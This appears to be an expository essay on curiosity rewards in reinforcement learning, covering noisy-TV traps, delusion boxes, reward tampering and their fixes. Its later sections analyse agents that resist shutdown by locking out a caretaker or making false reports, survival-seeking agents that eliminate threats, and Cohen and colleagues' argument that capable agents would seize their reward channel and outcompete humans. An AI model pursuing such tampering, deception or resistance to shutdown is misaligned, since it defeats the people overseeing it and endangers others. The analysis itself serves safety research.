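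The information-seeking agent gets its utility from the weights. It measures how uncertain it is about which hypothesis is true, before and after an observation, and its utility is the difference:

$$u = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})$$

where $H$ is entropy. A misleading observation can make this negative, but on average it never is. The expected surprisal of an observation splits much as the curious agent's did, with information gain in place of the predictor's remaining ignorance:

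$$H(\rho) = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}})\bigr]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The entropy-seeker is rewarded for the whole sum, and the information-seeker only for the last term. Three things the agent might look at illustrate the difference: a closed room whose lamp is equally likely to be on or off, a coin the agent knows to be fair, and a bent coin that comes up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, where the agent has no idea which.

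| What the agent looks at | Expected surprisal, first look | Noise | Information gain | Expected surprisal after a thousand looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp in a closed room | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Bent coin | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 bits |

An entropy-seeker starts out indifferent between the three, since each offers one bit of entropy. Later it prefers the fair coin, which still offers one bit on every flip after the lamp offers none. An information-seeker goes to the lamp first. It then flips the bent coin for a while, but the expected gain falls to about 0.21 bits by the second flip. The expected gain from all the flips together is at most one bit, because the agent was unsure between only two possibilities. It has no reason to flip the fair coin, which can't teach it anything.

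An information-seeking agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. Once a source has nothing left to teach it, the agent gets no more reward from it, so noise can't keep the agent watching indefinitely.

But the protection depends on the hypotheses. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the noise term is zero for all of them, and the two parts of the sum reduce to one. An information-seeker without the hypothesis that a screen might be random would treat static as information, as Orseau's earlier agent did. If it has this hypothesis, it can come to believe that the screen is random and stop looking.

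### The gridworld demonstrations

*AIXIJS*, a master's thesis (Aslanides, 2016), implements scaled-down versions of these agents in software that runs in a web browser. They keep explicit probabilities over a small set of possible worlds and plan by simulating possible futures, typically six steps ahead. In most experiments the world is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. One square holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 three times out of four, and the agent can recognise it only by the reward.

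To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue square that rewrites the agent's sensors to show full reward, much like the tile that Majha and colleagues used three years later. A reward-seeking agent first searched for the dispenser as usual, but when the blue square came within its planning range, it went straight there. Afterwards it had no reason to prefer any action, since every action gave the maximum reward.

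This is a delusion box with a single setting, and the agent's behaviour matches Ring and Orseau's argument. A knowledge-seeker, which the demonstration doesn't include, would probably avoid the blue square, at least at first, because an agent whose reward reading never changes can't tell a dispenser from an empty square.

In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a different square next to the agent's starting position. This square gave random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly, while the information-seeker explored the maze normally.

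He designed that square as a trap, so the result mostly confirms the theory. The experiments without a noise square are more revealing, because the entropy-seekers got stuck on a source of noise anyway. In one setting the agents knew the layout of the maze and how often the dispenser gave a reward, but not where it was. Once an entropy-seeker found the dispenser, the only thing in the maze it couldn't predict was whether the dispenser would give a reward on the next step, so it stayed there for the rest of the run. The information-seeker, with nothing left to learn, wandered at random. Over 200 steps it covered 77% of the maze on average, against 66% for each of the entropy-seekers. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 21 to 30 percentage points), and part of the information-seeker's lead came from its random wandering.

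The gap was clearer when the agents also had to learn the maze's layout and couldn't rule out further dispensers. In that setting, the information-seeker covered 99% of the maze, the Square agent 87% and the Shannon agent 73%. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's lower coverage to its planning. Surprisal has no upper limit, so the planner gives too much weight to very improbable outcomes and keeps the agent pursuing them.

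The dispenser was the only source of noise in the maze, so the entropy-seekers also collected a lot of reward, more than an agent that had the same starting beliefs and planning budget but was trying to maximise reward. Aslanides thought a bug in the planner was unlikely and left the difference unexplained. The result is partly a coincidence of the design, which put the randomness and the reward in the same place. The score alone would therefore have made the two agents stuck on noise look like the best players in the maze.

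### Utilities that refer to the world

Hibbard responded to the delusion box by proposing a different kind of utility function. Ring and Orseau's agents compute utility from their observations, so anything that controls the observations also controls the utility. Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of that model. He arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are doing, not how things look to him. If he watches a film on television, it updates his picture of a make-believe world but not his picture of the real one.

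His worked example has three switches that change in a regular cycle, except that one of them comes out wrong 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite both of its readings with any values it chooses, which makes a simple delusion box. With its readings intact, it can always work out the third switch, because that switch copies a visible one with a delay of one step. If it overwrites the readings, it can't see the 1% errors as they accumulate, and after about a hundred steps its guesses would be right only two times in three. So the agent leaves the readings alone. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would have no reason to keep looking.

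The remedy works because the utility is defined in terms of something outside the agent, the hidden switch. A curiosity reward seems hard to define this way, because prediction error depends on the predictor as well as the world. Hibbard does find an earlier role for curiosity. His agent needs some motive to explore while it is still learning its model, and he suggests that the knowledge-seeker's utility could provide it. If the world contains a noisy television, the designer should choose the information-seeking version, because otherwise the agent may spend its whole training period watching static.

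Hibbard also doubts that knowledge-seeking suits most purposes. People will want agents for many different tasks, and an agent that seeks only knowledge can still take harmful steps to get it.

### Is the television a delusion box?

Comparing two boxes shows where the noisy TV fits. A predictable box runs exactly the program the agent gives it, as in Ring and Orseau's paper. A random box shows observations, including the reward reading, drawn uniformly at random. Ring and Orseau argue for the predictable-box entries in the first three rows of the table. The entropy-seeker's choice of the random box follows from Hibbard's condition, and the remaining entries follow from the agents' utilities.

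| Agent | Predictable box | Random box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | uses it to show itself full reward | uses it only if the world pays less than the random average |
| Prediction-seeking | uses it to show itself something it can forecast | avoids it |
| Entropy-seeking | avoids it while the world is still unpredictable | uses it forever |
| Information-seeking | avoids it while there is something left to learn | avoids it, perhaps after a few looks to establish that it is random |

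For an entropy-seeker, a television showing static works like the random box. It supplies utility at a steady rate regardless of what happens elsewhere, and the agent only has to stand in the right place. If the screen fills the agent's view, the observations may be the same as those from a random box. The agent doesn't know in advance which part of its action programs a box and which part moves it around the world, so it treats going to the television and switching on the box as two actions with similar results. Orseau's word "self-delusion" fits in this sense.

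In Ring and Orseau's notation, though, the agent in front of the television has left $d_t$ as the identity function, so it sees exactly what the environment sends. If it turns round, it sees the corridor as it is. A random box would have to replace the agent's whole observation to yield the full rate, and while the box was on, the agent could not see a door opening beside it.

This makes the television easier to leave than a random box. If there are 256 possible pictures, the box gives 8 bits of surprisal at every step. No view of the world can have a higher expected surprisal, so the agent has nothing to gain by looking away. The television with sixteen channels gives 4 bits. An agent watching it can still notice something more surprising across the room, and may go and look if the surprises come often enough.

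An agent can have an unblocked view of the world and still delude itself. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeker in its box can still reason and receive information from the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward. It sees the corridor as well as the television-watcher does, yet everyone agrees that it is deluding itself. Unlike the television-watcher, which has altered none of its readings, the reward-seeker has altered its reward.

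A prediction-seeking agent can also get stuck without a delusion box, much as a curious agent can at a noisy television. In a dark, silent room where nothing ever happens, it can stay and predict every observation correctly. A curious agent would leave at once because the room is so predictable.

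## A badly chosen reward or a corrupted one

An agent watching TV static does what its designer's formula rewards, so its reward seems badly chosen. An agent that wireheads by overwriting its stored reward gets a number the formula would never have produced, which suggests that its reward has been corrupted.

Saying that the agent "maximises the objective as written" doesn't quite separate the two cases, because the overwriting agent also maximises something its designer built, the number in a certain piece of memory. A thought experiment separates them better.

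### Sealing the reward machinery

Would the reward still lead the agent astray if a designer could seal off everything that produces it: the camera, the predictor, the program that compares forecast with observation, and the memory that stores the result? The agent could still walk around the building, look at things and press buttons, but it could not halt, alter or bypass any of these parts.

The television's reward would still mislead an agent behind the seal. The sixteen channels still give a reward of 4 bits a step, whether the agent finds the set running, uses a remote or builds its own box of flickering lights. But the agent can't loosen the camera cable, stop the predictor's training or overwrite the stored reward, so the reward no longer misleads it in those cases. The seal therefore separates building the box of lights from loosening the cable, which is also where the published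 definitions start to agree that the agent is tampering. They match partly because the seal covers the parts that those definitions protect.

The reverse experiment, which leaves the reward machinery open to tampering but gives the agent a perfect formula, is more informative. The formula rewards only useful exploration, so the television no longer attracts the agent. An agent that overwrites its reward keeps doing so, because the largest number the memory can hold is higher than any reward a formula would produce.

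The separation isn't perfect. A formula that rewarded only improvement in the predictor would also remove the reason to scramble the camera or halt the predictor's training, since the predictor can't improve by watching static or once its training stops. So two of the three clear cases of tampering attract a curious agent because of the same flaw in the formula that makes the television attractive, while the third, overwriting, doesn't depend on that flaw.

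The seal also can't be complete, because the predictor must keep training on whatever the agent sees. The agent therefore keeps some influence over its reward even when it can't tamper with the machinery that computes it.

Proposed remedies divide in roughly the same way. To prevent tampering, researchers protect the reward process, as Africa and Ting recommend, or redesign how the agent uses its reward, as in current-reward-function optimisation. Neither remedy changes what the agent is rewarded for. Researchers working on curiosity traps change the reward formula and leave the rest of the system alone.

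### Paying for improvement

The oldest repair is the one that Schmidhuber proposed in November 1991, which rewards the drop in error and ignores its size. With $e$ for the error on the step just taken and $\theta_t$ for the predictor's weights before training on it,

$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1})$$

If an object's prediction error starts at 8 and halves with each look, a prediction-error reward gives the agent 8, 4, 2 and so on. The new reward is the drop in error, so it gives 4, 2, 1 and so on. These rewards never total more than 8, however long the agent looks, because the sum of the drops is the first error minus the last. The sixteen-channel television's error starts at 8 bits and ends at 4, so the agent gets a total reward of 4 bits from it and nothing after that.

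That works for average errors, but on a single observation the difference can mislead, because the predictor has just trained on that observation. Suppose it forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin and the coin comes up heads, which counts as 1. The squared error is 0.25. If training moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome, to 0.55, the error on the same flip falls to 0.2025, and the agent gets a reward of 0.0475 even though its original forecast was the best possible. Tails gives the same reward. Smaller training steps shrink the reward, but it reaches zero only if the steps do. Bhaskara and Wang make the related complaint that the 1991 reward is noisy because it relies on a single-sample estimate.

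Hou and colleagues get round this by comparing averages. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, the predictor updates every so many steps, and a second network, the error model, learns how large the previous version's errors were for each observation and action. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g$ is the error model's estimate and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current predictor's error on the new observation, both as logarithms. On static, the old and new versions do equally badly on average, so the expected reward is about zero. The logarithm makes the reward proportional: cutting an error from 8 to 4 pays the same as cutting it from 0.08 to 0.04.

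Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero exactly when the observations carry no information about the predictor's weights, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. The proof assumes that the noise follows the same normal distribution everywhere, and they acknowledge that the case without that assumption is hard to analyse. The proof also gives only a lower bound on the reward, so the reward could still be large when little information is gained.

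Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object to reading progress off the error at all. A network's error sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly, and a reward based on the drop would pay nothing during the flat stretch, when the network may be building the structure that makes the drop possible. They look at the weights instead. For each observation, training computes a gradient, which says for every weight which way to move it, and how strongly, to reduce the error. A running average of recent gradients is the momentum. The reward multiplies the two, weight by weight, ignores the sign, rescales and adds up:

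$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \left| \frac{g_i(x)\, m_i}{s_i} \right|$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, $m_i$ its momentum, $s_i$ a scale that keeps weights with large gradients from dominating, and $d$ the number of weights. If a learnable pattern pushes a weight by +1 on every observation, the momentum approaches 1 and the product stays large. A coin whose odds the predictor has already learned pushes the weight up on heads and down on tails, so the momentum and the reward both hover around zero.

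### Subtracting the noise

Another fix subtracts from the prediction error the part that learning can't remove. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this with a predictor that outputs both a forecast and an estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2$, which describes how far the truth typically lies from the forecast. The reward is the squared error minus $\eta\hat\sigma^2$, averaged over the pixels, where $\eta$ is a weight. For the coin, the squared error is 0.25 and the variance estimate settles at 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is zero.

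The predictor learns the variance by minimising, for each pixel,

$$\frac{(\text{error})^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

A large variance estimate makes the first term small, so that term alone would push the network to treat everything as unpredictable. The second term penalizes large estimates. If the average squared error is $m$, the two balance at $\hat\sigma^2 = m/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Mavor-Parker and colleagues used on handwritten digits, the estimate moves towards whatever error is left, including error that more training would remove. A predictor that learns to estimate its errors faster than it corrects them would therefore give the agent little reward for exploring something difficult but learnable, because neither the formula nor the network can distinguish "random" from "not learned yet".

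Bhaskara and Wang reach a similar reward from a different starting point. They argue that a designer wants a predictor that does well on everything the agent has seen, so the ideal reward after each training step is the total improvement over the agent's whole history. Recomputing the error on that history at every step would be far too slow. But when the improvements are summed over a run without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the halving object, and each step contributes its error at the time of the visit minus the error that will remain when training ends. A small extra network, the critic, estimates the remaining error from the predictor's error just after each update. If the critic's estimate equals the error after a single update, the reward becomes Schmidhuber's drop in error.

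### What the tests showed

Bhaskara and Wang tested their reward on a 30 by 30 grid, with the left half learnable, the right half pure noise, and the agent starting on the boundary. Late in training, an agent rewarded for raw error spent none of its steps in the learnable half. Their agent spent about 70% of its steps there, and an agent that was told the true noise level spent about 95%. They write that their agent learns "to almost entirely avoid the noisy half", but this overstates the result, since it still spent about 30% of its steps in the noisy half. Their agent's predictor had the lowest error of the methods they compared, apart from the agent that knew the noise level.

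Hou and colleagues compared several rewards on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always leads to the same image and a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. The reward of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and until then it was higher for the random pairs. So subtracting the noise works eventually, but an agent may waste its early exploration on the noisy TV while its noise estimate is still settling.

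They also tried a three-room maze seen through a camera. One version had a wall of random pixels, and another had an action that replaced the view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340 out of 2,176. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered places did slightly better.

Their test on Mountain Car, a simple task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, gives a clearer sign that robustness has a downside. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

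| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, plain prediction error on inverse-dynamics features explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring, but with noise its exploration nearly collapsed. The method in the second row rewards the agent where separately trained predictors disagree. On static, their predictions all drift towards the same average, so the disagreement fades. Under noise, this method scored six points below Learning Progress Monitoring, whose results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so the gap is not strong evidence that either is better.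 The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues did badly even without noise, although it had explored well in their own grid worlds, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the environment.

Blad and colleagues ran a more artificial test in which the agent chose among four groups of images, whose labels were 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% random. An agent rewarded for error sampled the noisiest group far too often, and its overall error during training was 23% higher than with random choice. With the momentum-based reward, the agent sampled all four groups about equally, neither favoring nor avoiding the noisier ones, and learned no faster than an agent choosing at random.

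In their other experiment, which has no television, the agent passes through a chain of rooms with closed doors and sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, it sees things that weren't in its previous view, so the predictor can't forecast them however long it trains. Inverse-dynamics features don't remove this unpredictability, for the same reason they fail against a television with a remote. The agent rewarded for prediction error spent more time turning and less time moving forward, and the difference grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms it did barely better than an agent with no curiosity, while the same system with the momentum-based reward still solved the task.

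Nobody installed this curiosity trap. The agent gets its noise by turning its head, which is clearly not tampering, so protecting the reward machinery from interference would make no difference.

### The formula as a stand-in

A defender of the wireheading label can reply that the designer never wanted prediction error. The designer wanted useful exploration and wrote a formula that usually goes with it, so an agent that gets the payment without the exploration has done much the same as one that seizes the channel. *BAMDP Shaping* puts this reply in mathematical form. Its framework treats learning itself as a decision problem, in which the agent's situation includes everything it has seen so far. If $s$ is the agent's physical state and $h_t$ its history, the value of its information is

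$$V^*(s, h_t) - V^*(s, h_0)$$

where $V^*$ is the return that the best possible learner would expect and $h_0$ is the history it started with. Information is worth something only if it helps the learner earn more.

The paper's example is a caterpillar on a weed that gives a reward of 21 a step. A neighbouring bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 a step and otherwise gives nothing, and each move between the plants subtracts 5. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Going to look at the bush, and returning if it is bare, is worth 600, because what the caterpillar finds can change what it does afterwards. Watching a television in the garden would have no information value, however surprising the pictures, because it couldn't change where the caterpillar eats.

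On this account the television-watcher is reward hacking, which the paper defines as settling on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real one. The definition doesn't mention tampering, and it also covers the racing boat that circled for points. It supports the claim that the agent didn't do what its designer wanted, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the reward formula or the reward channel.

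The proposed fix does suggest that the problem is in the formula. The designer rewards changes in a quantity $\phi$, calculated as $\gamma\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}}$, rather than $\phi$ itself. Suppose the corridor has a $\phi$ of 2 and the television a $\phi$ of 5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, walking up to the television gives a bonus of $0.99 \times 5 - 2 = 2.95$, but each further step there gives $-0.05$, so going there and staying forever gives a discounted total of $-2$. Any other route from the corridor also totals $-2$, so the bonus can't make the television more attractive than anywhere else in the long run.

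The researchers rebuilt the curiosity reward on this pattern. One part uses the error of a fixed predictor, which draws the agent to unfamiliar places. The other uses the best accuracy the learning predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. They tested it in a row of eight squares with a reward at the far end and a television near the start. The agent reliably ended up watching television and collected almost none of the real reward when the ordinary curiosity reward was set high enough. With the rebuilt reward, it found the far end sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept going there.

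However, the framework needs a real reward to measure against. An agent whose only reward is curiosity has no task that information could help with, so by this definition exploring any room is worth as little as watching the television. Information can also be learnable but useless. *BAMDP Shaping* warns that even information gain can distract an agent in a world with many irrelevant things to learn, and gives the example of a television with infinitely many different useless channels, which would hold an agent rewarded for novelty. Fixes that remove noise would not get an agent away from an endless series of learnable trivia. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted to know.

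### Whether a right formula exists

If the only trouble is a badly chosen formula, we might expect a good one to exist. Viteri and colleagues investigate this without assuming a task. They compare two ways of exploring by asking whether the record collected under one could replace the record the other would have produced. For example, inspecting a machine is strictly better exploration than playing with its buttons if the agent that inspects can use its notes to imitate the other agent's notes in every possible world, but the reverse is impossible.

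Their environment is the machine with the alarm, where an agent that maximises surprisal keeps the display running and skips the inspection that would reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting is strictly better exploration, but other rewards also lead the best policy to skip it. A bonus for rarely seen observations rewards the display's variety, and in runs of 64 steps or more, every best policy for that bonus skips the inspection. So does every best policy for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Empowerment is one bit whenever the display will respond to a button and zero when the display is off.

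Information gain does better because, with any discounting or over any fixed number of steps, the best policy inspects. It fails if the agent adds up its information gain over an unlimited future without discounting. Every policy then gets exactly two bits, because an agent that skips the inspection can learn the same amount by waiting. After ten silent ticks, it puts the odds of a later alarm at about 1 in 1,000, and its uncertainty keeps shrinking towards zero. Inspecting therefore doesn't increase the total, although the waiting agent might still be wrong at any moment.

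This defect is much milder than the others. It appears only with unlimited patience, and only if the agent is required to be right in every possible world. Most designers would be satisfied with an agent that was 99.9% sure.

A reward that measures how far beliefs move can also make an agent prefer to learn less, more slowly. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, distinguished by four unknown bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. The reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities. Learning all four bits at once moves one world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of $15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875$. Learning a single bit always gives a reward of 1, because half of the probability moves from the ruled-out worlds to the others. Learning three bits one at a time therefore gives 3,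 so the agent prefers the second action. Information gain avoids this because four bits give a reward of 4 whether they arrive together or separately.

Viteri and colleagues find that undiscounted information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them a nonzero probability from the start. They also construct a score that does so for any collection of worlds, but prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. Their only experiment compares three-step plans in small artificial worlds and trains no agents. In some worlds, no reward is enough. For example, if the agent can read one of two hidden bits and never the other, no reward can make it learn both.

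A correct formula for the curiosity reward exists for simple settings, but in other settings the designer has to approximate it. Any approximation could still leave a trap like the noisy TV. An agent caught in one would not have a corrupted reward, because the approximation was flawed before the agent took any action.

### Forgetting in order to learn again

Rewarding improvement in prediction creates its own problem. Prediction error depends on the world and one version of the predictor, but improvement depends on two versions. In a building the predictor already knows, the agent can therefore earn reward only when the predictor itself changes. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, so an agent can collect reward for relearning what it has lost.

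Suppose two adjacent rooms each have a prediction error of 8 that halves every time the agent looks, and the reward equals the drop in error. If the predictor retains what it learns, the agent can get at most 16 from the two rooms combined. But if the predictor is so small that learning one room erases what it knew of the other, the agent gets 4 from looking at the first room and 4 from looking at the second, by which time the first room's error is back at 8. The agent can alternate forever and get 4 per step, for a total discounted reward of 400 at a discount factor of 0.99. After the first look, the error in one room rises by 4 whenever the error in the other falls by 4, so the predictor makes no overall progress.

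A reward that counted both rooms would notice this and pay nothing after the first look. The four repairs differ in how close they come:

| Reward | What the formula implies for a forgotten room |
|---|---|
| Bhaskara and Wang | Pays again, since the reward looks only at the step just taken |
| Hou and colleagues | Charges the agent on its return, as long as the error model remembers the earlier, smaller error |
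| Blad and colleagues | Pays little if the agent alternates quickly, because opposing changes cancel in the momentum, but may pay if it alternates slowly |
| *BAMDP Shaping* | Pays nothing until the predictor beats its previous best accuracy |

These entries follow from the formulas, and none of the four papers works through the case. The charge in the second row could disappear, because Hou and colleagues train the error model on a fixed-length queue of recent errors, and a long stay elsewhere would push errors from the old room out of the queue. But their predictor keeps training on a store of past observations, which should reduce forgetting.

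The published experiments address the worry only indirectly, since they measure how much of an environment the agent covers, how well it scores or how it divides its time. A forgetting loop would show up as an intrinsic reward that stays high after the agent has stopped reaching new places. Hou and colleagues report the opposite in Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward declined as exploration slowed and jumped only when the agent entered a region it had never seen, after about 20 million steps. In the image experiment, Blad and colleagues included a simple reward equal to the absolute change in a group's error, which is the same whether the error rises or falls. Under that reward, the agent's choices swung back and forth between groups. This looks a little like the loop, but Blad and colleagues attribute it to an unstable estimate.

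An agent that did learn to alternate between the rooms would be an awkward case for the sealed-machinery test. The predictor forgets through ordinary training, without the agent having to touch it, so by that test the reward is badly chosen. But the designer relied on the predictor to keep what it had learned, and the agent's choice of where to look makes that assumption fail. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that is a reason to call the behavior tampering. The television-watcher doesn't raise this difficulty, because its predictor doesn't forget the sixteen pictures.

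## How much harm a curiosity trap can do

An agent stuck in front of a television wastes time and electricity. The wireheaded agents that safety researchers worry about would cause more harm, because they would take over their surroundings to keep the reward coming. This could be a real difference between the two failures, or it could come from comparing weak agents in simulators with imagined agents that are far more capable.

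### Three limits on a reward

A "bounded" reward can mean a limit on the reward per step, on the total reward, or on the damage the agent does while collecting it. A noisy TV limits only the reward per step.

The sixteen-channel television gives an agent that knows the odds 4 bits a step on average. The most any screen can give depends on the agent's camera. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can carry 56,448 bits, and pure static that filled the view would reach that figure. An agent that overwrites its stored reward gets the largest possible number at once and can't improve on it, while a curious agent receiving 4 bits a step could still get much more from a noisier source.

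The total reward has no such ceiling. A thousand steps in front of the television give 4,000 bits, and a million steps give 4 million. Discounting makes the return finite, 400 bits at a discount factor of 0.99, but after a thousand steps the discounted reward still to come is 400 bits, so the agent would lose as much from an interruption then as at the start. An agent rewarded for learning progress loses nothing if the television is switched off after it has learned the channels.

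A limit on reward, per step or in total, doesn't limit damage. Suppose the agent can power its screen from a spare socket or by diverting electricity from the rest of the building, and the second way is slightly more reliable. Either way, it earns 4 bits of reward for each step the screen runs. The reward depends only on prediction error, so the agent diverts the electricity.

### Lost time and a failed task

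Researchers have observed little harm from noisy TVs. The agents in the maze with a television were slow to find the goal, but they could only move and change channels, so they couldn't damage anything. A stuck agent is also easy to spot, because it stops reaching new places.

Curious agents do seek out danger in games, however. In their random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in the game Pitfall! behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them and the predictor is less accurate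 on them than on safe ones.

The agent also had little reason to avoid dying. The curiosity part of its return continued past the end of a game, so the main penalty for a death was going back to places it already knew. This is harmless in a game, but a robot that had the same reward and treated disappearing bridges the same way would probably break itself, and might hurt anyone underneath. This fault differs from the noisy TV because the hazards attracted the agent by being rare, not random, but it shows that a curiosity reward doesn't always make an agent sit still.

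Reward tampering has done about as little harm in experiments as curiosity traps have. The agents that went to the blue tile in Majha and colleagues' grid stayed there, and the language models that graded themselves wrote poor summaries. The frightening cases of wireheading come from arguments about more capable agents, so the fair comparison is with a more capable curious agent.

### Guarding the screen

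Give the agent in front of the television the ability to plan, and suppose that on every step there is a probability $q$ that a caretaker switches the set off for good. The agent has already learned the rest of the building, so it would get nothing after that. Its return is

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 1 in 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to about 201 bits, compared with 400 if the agent could lock the caretaker out. Fitting a lock takes the agent away from the screen, and the caretaker may come before it finishes, but the agent still gains by fitting one if the job takes 34 steps or fewer.

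If the caretaker comes once in 10,000 steps on average, the lock raises the return from 396 to 400 bits, and the agent wouldn't leave the screen for even one step to fit it. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, would spend up to 86 steps on the lock, because the same rare caretaker reduces its return from 4,000 bits to about 3,637.

The lock could be anything that keeps the noise coming, such as a spare generator, a hidden switch or a false report that the television has already gone. The calculation is the same for each and has no term for the caretaker's interests. It assumes that the agent knows about the caretaker, can foresee the effect of a lock and can fit one. No agent in the maze experiments met any of these conditions. An agent rewarded for learning progress could meet all three and still have no reason to fit a lock, because it gains nothing more from a television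 it has finished learning.

### From full reward to self-preservation

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about the delusion box by a stricter route. In the second half of their paper, the world can read and rewrite the agent's program. If something replaces the program, the agent is in effect dead, even if its body keeps moving. They define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program. It gets a utility of 1 on every step where that program is still in place and 0 otherwise.

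They then compare it with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box, in a deliberately simple case. The only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of zero. The box leaves the rest of the observation alone, so the agent can still see what the world is doing, including what its true reward would have been. The argument has two steps:

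1. While its program is intact, the best possible reward-seeker sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1.
2. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0.

The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. The two agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. This result applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour in the limit.

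So full reward doesn't make this agent passive. It still has something to lose, and it can see threats coming because it altered only its reward reading. For a related agent, which uses the box to fake reaching a goal, they suggest that it might first look for a safe state "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". The survival agent can also be timid. If an action once deleted its program for a single step before the world restored it, the agent may never try that action again, even if the danger has long gone.

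Ring and Orseau say that an agent that seeks surprise can't be reduced to a survival agent. They assume that a replaced agent receives predictable input, so an agent has to stay intact to be surprised. But staying intact isn't enough, because an intact agent gets no surprises in a world it has already learned.

A noisy television closes most of that gap. The surprise-seeker gets 1 whenever its best guess is wrong, and with sixteen equally likely channels it is wrong 15 times out of 16. An intact agent with a working television therefore gets about 0.94 a step, while a replaced agent gets nothing. The surprise-seeker's best policy is now close to the survival agent's, except that it must also keep the television working. This extends their argument to a case they excluded, since all their environments are deterministic and can't contain a truly random screen.

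### Agents that intervene in their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, makes the best-known argument that a capable agent would do great harm to secure its reward. Cohen explains it step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

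In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen so far. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent could put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would reject the distal model. Its best plan would then be to control what the camera sees for as long as possible.

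The argument needs six assumptions. The agent must

1. form theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would;
2. plan rationally under uncertainty, including about whether a test is worth its cost;
3. not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model;
4. have a cheap way to test the two models;
5. have some possible way to take control of its reward; and
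6. be able to win against people who try to stop it.

The interviewer objected that an agent could get what it wants by sealing itself in a room with its sheets of paper. Cohen replied, "what if a comet comes?" People mind spending energy, but an agent that counts only reward doesn't. If taking more resources lowers the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent takes them. Over the next million years, that precaution adds about 0.9 years of full reward on average. The gain is tiny compared with the total, and the reward per step never exceeds 1, but the agent has no better use for the resources.

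According to a University of Oxford summary of the research, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

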